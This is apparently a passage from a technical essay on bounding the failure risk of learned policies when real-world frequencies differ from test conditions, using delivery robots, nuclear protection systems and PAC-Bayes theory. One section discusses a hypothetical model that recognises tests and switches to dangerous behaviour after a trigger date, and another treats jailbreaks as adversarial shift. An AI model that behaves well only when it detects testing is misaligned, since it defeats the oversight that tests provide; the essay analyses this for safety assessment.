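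In continuous control, actions are quantities such as a steering angle, and a learned policy is nearly always slightly off. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that these errors can grow as fast as 2^T over T decisions. Robot engineers often use action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), fairly short chunks stop the error from growing with the length of the run, provided the physical system is stable enough to settle by itself after a disturbance. For smooth, deterministic systems in general, the 2026 paper finds that the worst-case error with chunks of k actions still grows at least as fast as (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 decisions, that is a factor of 121 with chunks of ten, compared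 with about a million for single actions.

Whether an estimate includes this effect depends on who was steering during the tests. The developer's 3,000 crossings include it, because the robot steered and any drift happened during the run. A score that compares the policy's choices with an expert's recordings leaves it out, however many recordings there are.

### People who look for failures

Some people benefit from a failure and will try to cause one. Plaut classifies "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get past a language model's safeguards, as adversarial distribution shift, unlike the change from one hospital to another. The frequency of such inputs in ordinary use does not indicate how often people will send them once they know they work.

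A situation that rarely arises by chance can become frequent if someone profits from causing it. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 5,000 crossings a day, and the traffic signal is dark at 1 in 10,000 of them. A thief notices that a robot is easy to rob just after a driver has braked hard for it, and that covering a signal with a black bag makes this happen half the time. If a parcel is worth £30 to him, an attempt brings in £15 on average. Each attempt costs him £5 in time and trouble, so he makes £10 and needs 20 attempts to recover the £200 worth of time he spent finding the trick. His profit doesn't depend on how often signals fail by themselves. Ten such thieves, each covering five signals a day, would raise the share of crossings with dark signals to about 1 in 100. If parcels were worth £8, an attempt would bring in £4 and cost £5, so the thieves would have no reason to cover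 signals and the share would stay at 1 in 10,000.

The thief's profit also depends on how badly the robot copes with dark signals. When a power cut causes them, their frequency doesn't depend on the policy's failure rate, but people searching for weaknesses will choose to repeat the situations in which the policy fails most often. Repairing the policy therefore also makes those situations less frequent. If the developer lowers the failure rate at dark signals from 50% to 10%, an attempt brings in £3 on average, which is less than it costs, so the thieves stop and the risk falls by much more than a factor of five.

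The developer won't learn this from ordinary test crossings, because nobody has a reason to rob a robot in a trial. She could pay people to look for failures, record how much time and money they needed, and compare that with what a thief stands to gain. She couldn't use the number of failures they find to estimate a frequency, because that number depends on how long she pays them to look. Once the robot is in service, a run of similar failures at a few junctions would suggest that somebody has found a way to cause them.

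### A policy that recognises tests

A policy may behave well only under the conditions in which it is tested. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton on research from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that infers the current year from every input it receives. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that 2032 has arrived, and then it does something completely different. Before 2032 it will pass any number of ordinary tests, because their inputs all indicate an earlier year. On the first day of 2032, the share of real inputs that trigger the dangerous behavior jumps from about zero to nearly one.

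Testers could change the dates on the news articles they feed to the model. Hilton doubts that this would be enough, because a capable model may notice other details that do not fit, such as an unlikely president, and conclude that it is in a test. He also gives a reason from cryptography to think that testing from outside can fail completely. Some functions are quick to compute but very hard to run backwards, and if the dangerous behaviour depended on one, testers might have no practical way to construct an input that triggers it. He therefore looks for methods that examine the inside of a model.

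His model is imaginary, but real models partly have the ability it relies on. Recent measurements suggest that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, with better than chance accuracy though not reliably. Whether they also behave differently in tests needs separate evidence. Where behaviour does differ, Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift in itself.

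Tests still provide some information if the policy sometimes mistakes them for real use. Let w be the share of tests it mistakes for real use, and r its failure rate when it takes a situation for real use. Assume that it never fails in a test it recognises and never mistakes real use for a test. It then fails in a share wr of tests and a share r of real runs. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that wr is at most 1 in 1,000. If the policy recognises 95% of tests, w is 0.05 and the limit on r is 1 in 50. If it recognises all of them, w is zero and the tests put no limit on r. The developer could raise w by building tests from inputs recorded in real use, and could compare the policy's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar situations in real use.

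### A rate mistaken for a count

A situation can seem to have become frequent even though its rate has not changed. If a chatbot fails at one request in a million and answers a billion requests a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. The estimated rate was correct, but it will surprise anyone who mistakes it for a count. Under the assumed distribution, the delivery robot's risk is 0.00015 per crossing, so a single robot that makes 20 crossings a day would fail about once in 11 months. The fleet makes 5,000 crossings a day and would average three failures every four days with the same software on the same streets.

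A high success rate can likewise obscure the number of failures. Waymo reported that in over 96% of its 1,593 long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In up to 63 stops, then, someone had to retrieve the car, although some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

Dividing the number of times a situation occurs by the number of runs shows whether a surprisingly high count comes from scale or from a wrong frequency. If a fleet meets 50 dead signals in a day, the developer's assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000 is correct if the fleet made 500,000 crossings, but a hundred times too low if it made 5,000. When scale is the cause, she should keep the estimate and reconsider what risk is acceptable. A council that accepts one failure a year from a fleet making 5,000 crossings a day needs a risk of about 1 in 1.8 million per crossing. Showing this with 95% confidence would take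 about 5.5 million crossings without a failure.

Scale can also change the rate itself when many runs depend on the same limited resource. After the power failure, Waymo said it was adapting its confirmation requests, which dated from its early deployment, to the current size of its fleet. A remote team that can answer every request from 100 cars may fall behind with 1,000, even if each car meets dark signals as often as before. A risk estimate from the small fleet would then be too low for the large one, even though it used the correct frequency for every situation on the street.

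## How far a test-based bound moves when the frequencies are wrong

Wrong frequencies are an old problem in software reliability engineering. Engineers in that field use the term operational profile for a list of situation classes and the probability of each in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, and wanted developers to divide their effort among a program's functions accordingly. If testers also draw their test cases from the profile and the profile is right, the clean-record bound applies directly. If the profile is wrong, an engineer can often use the tests she has already run to calculate how far the bound moves.

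### Writing down a profile

Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, split the profile into the frequency of each class and the frequency of each input within its class. Engineers can estimate class frequencies fairly well from a limited period of observation, but there are far too many inputs to estimate the frequency of each one. Pietrantuono and colleagues therefore assume that a change in use alters the class frequencies but not the mix of inputs within each class. The two-class formula for the delivery robot rests on the same assumption.

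Even class frequencies can be hard to obtain. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, give the example of a spacecraft's flight control system, where physical events activate critical components and nobody knows beforehand how often those events will occur. Different customers may also use the same product differently. A separate profile for each group costs too much, so developers usually use a rough average. New functions later change how people use the product.

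The frequencies are easy to overlook when testing with a simulator. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that even if a plant model produces only inputs that the real plant could produce, it may be unsuitable for estimating reliability, because the inputs must also occur with the right probabilities. They randomised an existing deterministic plant model to imitate the distribution of inputs in operation.

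### The standard and the Sizewell B tests

A nuclear protection system meets four of the five assumptions that IEC 61508 attaches to the clean-record bound without much trouble. It normally resets after each reactor trip, so one test doesn't affect the next. Testers can easily recognise a failure, because the system should trip the reactor in every simulated incident. Thousands of tests are necessary anyway, and any failure restarts the count. The remaining assumption is that tests and operation share one distribution, so the engineers must test each type of incident in proportion to how often it happens at the plant.

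The assumptions come from Annex D of IEC 61508, Part 7, which requires test frequencies to match those in operation in only some of its clauses. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, quotes four of them. Two require the test data to follow the distribution in operation. The third accepts a uniform random sample of the input space, and the fourth has testers check each property of the program with equal probability. These last two methods would reproduce the frequencies in operation only by chance.

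Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers Annex D too thin for non-experts to apply successfully. He describes a case in which a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A profile that listed only the inputs the developer knew about would have left out jamming. IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex among the changes in the standard's third edition. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, that edition should be available in early 2027.

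Sizewell B's protection system has four hardware divisions that vote. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) report in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* that the 5,000 simulated demands, which supported a claim of 1 in 1,000, ran on only one of them. They show that when every component runs identical software, it does not matter which one engineers test, because all of them contain the same defects. By the same reasoning, a robot's developer can pool test crossings from different robots, as long as they all run the same policy and their hardware makes no difference.

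### A bound for any set of frequencies

In their earlier paper, Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a clean test record proves when the frequencies in use differ from those in the tests. Number the situation classes from 1 to m. The system has passed n_i tests in class i, and N tests altogether. Its unknown failure probability in that class is q_i, and the class makes up a share p_i of the runs in use. The risk in use is then

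R = p_1·q_1 + p_2·q_2 + … + p_m·q_m.

The probability that the system passes every test is

(1 − q_1)^(n_1) × (1 − q_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − q_m)^(n_m).

As in the simple clean-record bound, the confidence region contains every combination of failure probabilities for which this is at least α. The upper bound on risk is the largest R that any of these combinations produces.

R depends on the frequencies in use but the region does not, so a developer can keep one set of test results and recalculate the bound for each city.

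The exact calculation is awkward, because there are 2^m − 1 candidate solutions, or 31 for five classes. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each factor (1 − q_i)^(n_i) with exp(−n_i·q_i), which is never smaller. This enlarges the region slightly, so the bound can only rise. Taking logarithms then turns the condition into a simple sum:

n_1·q_1 + n_2·q_2 + … + n_m·q_m ≤ ln(1/α).

The right-hand side, about 3 at 95% confidence, limits how large R can be. Raising q_i by a small amount adds n_i times that amount to the left-hand side and p_i times that amount to R, so each unit of risk adds n_i/p_i to the left-hand side. To make R as large as possible, we therefore start with the class k that has the smallest n_i/p_i, which is the one with the fewest tests for its frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo compare the classes to bins. We fill bin k first, and move on to the bin with the next smallest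 ratio only if q_k reaches 1 before the left-hand side reaches its limit.

If the system has passed at least ln(1/α) tests in class k, which means 3 tests at 95% confidence or 5 at 99%, the budget runs out before that bin is full. Then q_k is ln(1/α)/n_k, every other failure probability is zero, and

R ≤ (p_k/n_k)·ln(1/α) = max(p_i/n_i)·ln(1/α).

With fewer tests in class k, the formula is still a valid bound but is higher than necessary.

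When the tests match use, p_i/n_i equals 1/N in every class, and the formula reduces to the ordinary ln(1/α)/N. When they don't, write p̂_k = n_k/N for the share of tests that fell in class k. The ordinary bound then grows by the factor

S = p_k/p̂_k,

which is the largest frequency ratio of any class. S is the same at every confidence level. It also has a simple interpretation in terms of wasted tests. If S is 2, the engineer would get the same bound by discarding tests from the better-covered classes until the rest were in the right proportions, which would leave her with half of them.

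For Sizewell B, 5,000 clean tests give a 95% bound of about 0.0006. The claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore holds at that confidence level as long as no type of incident is more than 1.67 times as frequent in operation as it was in the tests. At 99% confidence, this margin shrinks from 67% to less than 9%.

Unlike the two-class formula, S contains no failure rates. The system has not failed in any test, so there is no test data on where its remaining failures lie, and the bound has to allow for all of them being in class k. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) times the sum of p_i²/n_i, which can give too low a bound. That sum is the frequency-weighted average of the ratios p_i/n_i, but a safe bound must use the largest ratio.

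### Six tests of a rare class

The paper's numerical example has five classes and 3,000 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.001 if the classes appear in the same proportions in the tests as in use. The last column gives (p_i/n_i)·ln(1/α) for each class when class 3's frequency is 0.1 higher than expected and class 5's is 0.1 lower.

| Class | Tests passed | Share of tests | Share in use after the change | Resulting bound |
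|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

S is 0.102/0.002, or 51, and the approximate bound is 0.051. The exact bound is 0.040, because the exponential approximation is rather coarse for as few as six tests. Ehrenberger's formula gives only about 0.006. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

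Six tests without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39% on class 3 demands. When class 3 made up 0.2% of all demands, that rate would have added only 0.0008 to the total risk. At 10.2% of demands, it adds 0.040, or one failure in every 25 demands.

Bishop and Povyakalo propose adding N·Δp tests of any class whose assumed frequency may be too low by Δp. Here, 300 extra tests of class 3, bringing that class to 306, return the bound for the changed frequencies to 0.001. The bound is then most sensitive to class 1, which has 234 tests. If that class were more common by 0.1, the bound would be about 0.0023. (Their table has 0.0022, which looks like a misprint, since they describe a rise by a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests of every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class becomes more common by 0.1.

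### Why a few extra tests help so much

The 300 tests increase the total by 10% but the number in class 3 by a factor of 51. Spreading them instead over all classes in the original proportions would give class 3 less than one extra test on average, and its exact bound after the change would fall only from 0.040 to about 0.037.

When there are many rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for each. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 that a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires at 99% confidence. The claim then holds even if each of those classes makes up as much as one demand in 920. If an engineer had assumed a frequency of one in a million for some of them, the claim would still hold if their true frequency were 1,000 times higher.

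The delivery robot's developer very probably has no tests at dead signals. Suppose she wants to use her 3,000 clean crossings to bound the risk in the city where one signal in 100 is dead. She can't divide by n_k when n_k is zero, but she can still fill the bins. Because the dead-signal bin contains no tests, filling it uses none of the budget and adds its whole frequency, 0.01, to the risk. The entire budget then goes to ordinary crossings and adds 0.00099. Her bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, or one failure in 91 crossings. The robot's true risk there is 0.0051, so the bound is correct.

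Her frequency ratio is 100, but the bound grows only elevenfold, because a class can't add more to the risk than its own frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that a demand estimated at 1 in a million, with an uncertainty of 1 in 10,000, could raise the bound by a factor of 100. This can happen only if the original bound is far below 1 in 10,000. If the bound starts at 1 in 1,000, such a demand can raise it by only about a tenth.

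The developer needs about 30 extra crossings at dead signals (3,000 × 0.0099) to cover the change from one dead signal in 10,000 to one in 100. If the robot passed them all, she could claim the bound of 1 in 1,000 in the new city too. But the robot fails at half of all dead signals, so its chance of passing all 30 is less than one in a billion, and just five crossings would reveal the fault with 97% probability. She would then have to repair the policy and restart the count, but she would have found the fault before deploying the robot in the new city. The 30 crossings must be a fair sample of the dead signals the robot will meet, including those on dark streets during a power cut.

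### When only a maximum frequency is known

Sometimes an engineer knows only that no class makes up more than a share p_max of use. She can still guarantee a target risk q_t if each class has

n = (p_max/q_t)·ln(1/α)

tests without a failure. For 50 classes, none above 10% of use, a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires 300 tests per class, or 15,000 in total. That is five times the number she would need if she knew the profile. If she has no maximum at all, p_max is 1 and each class needs its own 3,000 tests, which makes 150,000.

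The required number is proportional to p_max, so any evidence that halves the maximum, such as the electricity company's records, also halves the tests.

Equal testing is wasteful when the engineer knows the profile. In the five-class example, if she divided 3,000 tests equally, each class would get 600. Class 5 accounts for half of all demands, so the bound would be 0.0025, compared with 0.001 if she tested in proportion to use.

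### What engineers found when they put errors into profiles

Several researchers have measured how wrong profiles affect reliability growth models. These models predict a program's future failure rate from the failures that testers find and repair, so they apply to software that does fail during testing.

Some studies found that errors in the assumed frequencies had a limited effect on reliability estimates. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, found that the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the frequencies in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a program whose faults they knew in advance, so they could compare each model's estimate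 with the program's actual reliability. They repeated the comparison for various operational profiles and found that errors in the frequencies did not greatly reduce accuracy, although the effect depended on how accurately testers had tested the program.

Chen, Mathur and Rego were less reassured in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*. They generated random flow graphs to represent programs, put errors into the profiles and applied four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, so findings about small errors can't simply be scaled up to large ones. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a case from industry, in which a large system's reliability in beta testing, a trial before general release, differed from what its developers expected. The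 paper attributes this to a difference in profiles.

Pietrantuono and colleagues call the experimental literature "quite contradictory" and attribute the disagreement to the choice of model and case study. The two-class formula suggests that the results also depend on the size of the frequency error and on how failures are spread across classes. If the developer's frequency for dead signals is too low by 10%, the robot's risk is about 3% higher than she thinks, because dead signals cause only a third of its failures. For a rare class, a small relative error in the frequency changes the risk by roughly that error times the class's share of all failures. If no class causes more than a fifth of the failures, the relative error in the risk is therefore at most about a fifth of the error in the frequency, much as Musa found. But if the frequency of dead signals is too low by a factor of 100, the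 risk is 34 times what she thinks. Small frequency errors thus have little effect on the estimate when failures are spread over many classes, but the estimate can be badly wrong when a rare class with a high failure rate becomes many times more common.

Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova studied how often each component of a program runs, not how often it fails. They modeled a program as components that pass control to one another with certain probabilities, and calculated how far a change in these probabilities could shift each component's share of executions. In a hypothetical version of a European Space Agency program, one component accounted for only 7% of executions. Its share could change by up to 650% of its original value, compared with limits of 90% to 125% for the others. They conclude that rarely executed components are the most sensitive, and note that these components usually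 handle critical functions such as error recovery.

These percentages are upper limits for any change of a given size, and the actual change can be much smaller. In the example, the probability that one component hands control back to an earlier one rises from 25% to 75%. Calculated directly, the rare component's share of executions rises from 7.1% to 8.3%, a relative increase of 17%. The shares of the two components that run before it rise by the same proportion. So a particular error in the profile may not affect a rare component more than others, even if that component is the most exposed to such errors.

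### Profiles that are uncertain or keep changing

Pietrantuono and colleagues object that conservative methods, such as worst-case bounds, usually require longer and more expensive testing than an accurate assessment would. They prefer to put a probability distribution on the class frequencies and update it as the software is used. Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, had already shown a quick way to convert uncertainty about the usage profile into uncertainty about the predicted reliability, using a model of how control passes through the system.

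Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_i for each class. The expected frequency of a class is its α_i divided by the sum of all of them, and each observed run adds 1 to the number for its class. (These numbers are unrelated to the α in the confidence level.) Suppose the robot's developer starts with 1 for dead signals and 9,999 for ordinary crossings, for an expected frequency of 1 in 10,000. The robot then makes 10,000 crossings in the new city and meets 100 dead signals. Her expected frequency becomes 101/20,000, or about 0.5%, which is half of what she observed. If she had started with 0.01 and 99.99, the initial expected frequency would have been the same, but it would now be 0.99%. She chooses the size of the starting numbers according to how much evidence she thinks her assumption is worth, and if she sets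 them too high, her estimate will be slow to follow a real change.

Their method treats the failure rates in different classes as independent, which they acknowledge as a limitation. It gives the developer an expected risk and a probability that the risk exceeds some threshold, both of which depend on her starting beliefs about failure rates. Bishop and Povyakalo's worst-case bound requires no such beliefs.

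### Choosing classes for a learned policy

The derivation of the worst-case bound does not depend on how the software was made, so the bound also applies to a learned policy, as long as the policy stays fixed and the tests in each class are independent draws from that class. Choosing the classes is harder. Nuclear engineers start from a list of plant incidents that their safety analysis already requires, but nobody has such a list for city streets.

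Ladkin shows why classes are needed. He considers an operating system for which a single test would consist of everything it receives between start-up and shut-down. The same sequence will hardly ever occur twice, and he concludes that nobody could practically show that future inputs follow the same distribution as recorded ones. The lack of repetition makes the distributions hard to compare, but it does not show that they differ, because two samples from one distribution need not have any value in common. No two street crossings are identical either, but once the developer has sorted them into classes, she can count each class in the tests and in use. She then has to assume that the mix within each class is the same in both.

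How finely she sorts crossings into classes determines which errors in the assumed frequencies she is protected against. In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 kinds of rare situation, she missed about 741 kinds in 3,000 crossings. If she treats all crossings as one class, her bound is 0.001, but it holds only if every kind is as frequent in use as in the source of her tests. If she puts each kind in its own class, she must allow for failure in all 741 untested kinds, which make up 7.4% of crossings, and the bound rises to about 0.075. If she then staged five tests of each of the 1,000 kinds and saw no failures, the bound would return to 0.001 and stay there even if any of the kinds became 16 times as frequent.

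Combinations of conditions add more classes to the list. The derivation assumes that each run belongs to exactly one class, so a dead signal in heavy rain needs a separate class from a dead signal in dry weather. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 classes, which require 5,120 tests at five per class.

A learned policy may also respond to features that its developer didn't use to define the classes. A developer testing the CoinRun agent might sort levels by the number of enemies and obstacles. If players later moved the coin from its usual place, the class frequencies would stay the same and S would still be 1, but the agent would miss the coin in most levels. The bound accounts for changes in how often each class occurs, but not for changes within the classes, such as the coin's new position.

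## Bounds that hold for a whole set of distributions

Bishop and Povyakalo's bound requires a list of situation classes. Without such a list, a developer can choose a set of distributions close to the assumed distribution, D, and bound the risk under the worst one. The bound then holds in use as long as U belongs to the set. Majumdar and colleagues proved such a bound for learned robot policies, starting from a guarantee under D alone. Unlike the clean-record bound, that guarantee uses the training environments as evidence.

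### A bound from the training environments

PAC-Bayes theory adds a penalty to a policy's average loss in training, because a learner that chooses among many policies may find one that suits the sample by luck. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of Valiant's model.) Before seeing any environment, the developer gives each candidate policy a probability. These probabilities form the prior, P0. Training replaces them with new probabilities, P, and the robot picks its policy at random according to P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training environments,

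R_D(P) ≤ R_train(P) + √( (KL(P‖P0) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

R_train(P) is the average loss on the training environments. KL(P‖P0) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities. It is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each policy's new probability to its old one. It is zero if training left the probabilities unchanged. If a developer's prior favours poor policies, the bound is still valid but looser, because training has to move further from the prior.

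In one of Majumdar and colleagues' simulations, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor drives for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders, and its loss is 1 if it hits a cylinder. The prior gives equal probability to each of its 50 steering rules. If training selected a single rule, the KL divergence would be ln 50, or 3.9. At 99% confidence, the penalty would then be 0.24 with 100 training environments and 0.026 with 10,000. The published bounds come from a tighter version of the inequality. With 100 training environments, the bound on the collision probability is 0.178, while the true probability, estimated on 100,000 fresh environments, is about 0.087. With 10,000 training environments, the bound is 0.096 and the estimate is 0.083.

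They also trained a policy for a small drone on 1,000 simulated courses, with a guarantee that it would avoid collisions on at least 88.6% of new ones. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights in a netted area. The guarantee covers only courses from the simulator's distribution, so the evidence about the netted area comes from the 20 flights.

### A budget for change

KL divergence can also measure how much the environments in use differ from those in training. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the divergence of U from D is at most some number B. This divergence is the average logarithm of the frequency ratio over environments drawn from U. When dead signals go from one crossing in 10,000 to one in 100, their frequency ratio is 100. Its logarithm is 4.6, and since it applies to 1% of crossings, it adds 0.046 to the average. Ordinary crossings become slightly rarer, which subtracts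 0.010, so the divergence is about 0.036.

To turn the budget into a bound on risk, sort the runs into failures and successes. Ignoring all other differences between runs can't increase the divergence, so the failure probability r under D and the failure probability r′ under U must satisfy

r′·ln(r′/r) + (1 − r′)·ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) ≤ B.

The developer inserts her upper bound for r and solves for the largest possible r′.

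Majumdar and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of cylinder sizes. Small cylinders were more common in training, while in the test all radii between 0.1 and 1.1 metres were equally likely. The divergence between the two mixes is 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision probability that covers every mix within that divergence is 0.197. The plain bound is 0.070, but it holds only for the training mix. In the test mix the robust policy collided about 8.2% of the time. A policy trained directly on the test mix did about as well, so 0.070 would very probably have been too low a forecast for that mix.

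More training environments would not bring the bound of 0.197 down to 0.082. Even if the developer knew that the risk under the training mix was exactly 0.054, the estimate for the plain policy, the risk in use could still be as high as 0.17 within the budget. With 5,000 environments from the test mix, the plain method gave a bound of 0.110, so a developer who can sample from U should use the plain method on those samples instead. Majumdar and colleagues knew the right budget because they had built both distributions, but the developer of the delivery robot would have to guess it.

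### What a budget lets a rare situation become

A developer can also limit the set by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 lets one run in 100 move to any situation. Alternatively, she can cap the frequency ratio, for example at 100. The table shows how common a single situation could become under each limit, and how far she would have to raise her bound of 1 in 1,000.

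| Limit on the set | A one-in-a-million situation could become | Dead signals (1 in 10,000) could become | A bound of 0.001 rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 0.0819 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 52 | 0.032 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 0.011 |
| Frequency ratio at most 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.100 |

The KL budget was barely large enough to cover a change in the size of some cylinders, but it also allows a one-in-a-million situation to become 10,000 times more common. That increase adds little to the KL divergence because the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and it is weighted by the situation's new frequency of 1%. Under the same budget, a one-in-a-billion situation could rise to about one run in 180. A developer who sets a KL budget based on ordinary variation, such as obstacle size, therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how common rare situations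 may become.

The cap is the strictest limit on a one-in-a-million situation, but it raises the bound the most because it lets all the situations in which failures occur become 100 times more common at once. Together, those failures may make up one run in 1,000. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares such sets by how fast the worst case rises as the set begins to grow. For losses in the upper tail, under total variation this rate depends on the largest possible loss; under smooth divergences such as KL, on the spread of losses within the tail; and under a cap, on the average loss in the tail.

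Unlike these limits, the Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar two situations are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the developer measures the distance between two crossings by comparing camera images, and a crossing with a dead signal is 0.1 units from one with a working signal. A limit of 0.01 on the Wasserstein distance would then allow a tenth of all crossings to change from working signals to dead ones, however rare dead signals were before. The same limit would allow only one crossing in 1,000 to change into something 10 units away.

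Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, base a PAC-Bayes bound on this distance. They object that the earlier robust bound accounts for a new distribution by adding a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This is true of its simplest form, which adds B, but the form behind the figure of 0.197 does depend on the policy, though only through its risk. Their bound instead adds L·ρ, where ρ is the Wasserstein budget and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the disturbance. Training then favours policies whose loss changes little when the disturbance changes.

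In their simulation with a budget of 0.08, the plain bound was too low under a shifted distribution at every sample size. The robust bound held, and the robust controller also had a lower loss. However, they chose a shift within the budget, and their algorithm covers only linear systems. The method also requires a loss that changes gradually. If the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision, L has no finite value.

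### The worst one percent of runs

If the frequency ratio is capped at c, the average loss is highest when the environments where the policy does worst are each c times as likely as under D and all others have probability zero. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so these environments account for a share 1/c of the runs under D. The worst case is therefore the average loss over the worst 1/c of runs, known as conditional value at risk. With a cap of 100, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of runs.

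When the loss is 0 or 1 and the risk under D is r, failures make up a share r of all runs. If r is below 1/c, they make up a share c·r of the worst 1/c of runs. Otherwise they fill it completely. Hence

worst-case risk = min(1, c·r).

The delivery robot's risk under D is 0.00015, so a cap of 100 gives a worst-case risk of 0.015. Its true risk in the city where one signal in 100 is dead is lower, at 0.0051, because dead signals are the only cause of failure that is more common there. The cap multiplies the risk much as the scale factor S multiplied the test-based bound, but it doesn't require a list of classes.

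According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), requiring a low failure probability under every distribution in a divergence set is equivalent to requiring a lower one under the assumed distribution. If a council accepts one failure in 1,000 and the cap is 100, the robot's risk under D must be at most 1 in 100,000. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. With the KL budget of 0.0819, the risk under D would have to be at most about 10^−39, which no test campaign could show. With a total-variation budget of 0.01, even zero risk under D would not be enough unless the robot could not fail in any situation. A budget of this size is workable when a policy fails in 5% of runs, as in the cylinder experiment, but not when a council wants a failure rate of 0.1%.

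A cap on the ratio doesn't help the developer choose between policies either, because c·r is smallest for the policy with the smallest r. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for the f-divergences, a large family that includes KL. When the loss is 0 or 1, the policy with the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk, as long as that worst-case risk is below 1. Training for the worst case then leads to the same policy as ordinary training. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the sets being too flexible, and recommend adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

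Situation classes can supply that structure. Suppose a rival robot fails at one ordinary crossing in 5,000 but at only one dead signal in 100. Its risk under D is 0.0002, which is worse than the original robot's 0.00015. If any environment can become up to 100 times as frequent, the rival still ranks worse, with a worst case of 0.020 against 0.015. If only dead signals as a class can become up to 100 times as frequent, the rival's worst case is 0.0003 and the original robot's is 0.0051, so the council would choose the rival.

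### Choosing the set

To choose a budget, someone has to judge again how common rare situations may become. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a rule that seems to avoid this judgement by basing the budget on the number of observations. When n observations fall into m classes and n is large, the KL divergence of the true frequencies from the observed ones is below

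χ²/(2n)

with 95% probability, where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For two classes and 3,000 crossings, this gives a budget of 0.00064, which would let dead signals rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600. A rise to 1 in 100 takes a budget of 0.036, more than 50 times as large. The rule covers only sampling error. It can't tell the developer how different the next city will be, because all 3,000 crossings come from this one.

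Some sets also leave out every situation to which the assumed distribution gives probability zero. Even with a ratio cap of 100, the probability of such a situation is at most 100 times zero, which is still zero. KL divergence is infinite if U gives such a situation any probability, so no KL budget is large enough to include it. An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), notes that total variation, unlike KL divergence, can include such situations. If the developer's simulator has no dead signals, or if she takes her frequencies from 3,000 crossings that happened to include none, then a KL budget or ratio cap of any size excludes dead signals. A total-variation budget allows for them, but she has no runs with dead signals and must assume that the robot fails there.

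A developer can also centre the set on a learned distribution. The method in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) learns a distribution over ways of transforming the training data, and its guarantee covers every distribution of environments within a given KL divergence of the learned one. The learned distribution could then include blacked-out signals, provided someone had made that transformation one of the options.

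Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, consider every distribution over a fixed domain whose entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, is within γ of the maximum. The distribution in use doesn't have to be close to the training distribution. This set is the same as a KL budget of γ around the uniform distribution, so a situation that is rare in the training data can still count fully. They prove that if a learner can reach the same average error on any training distribution, training on the uniform one gives the lowest worst-case error across the set.

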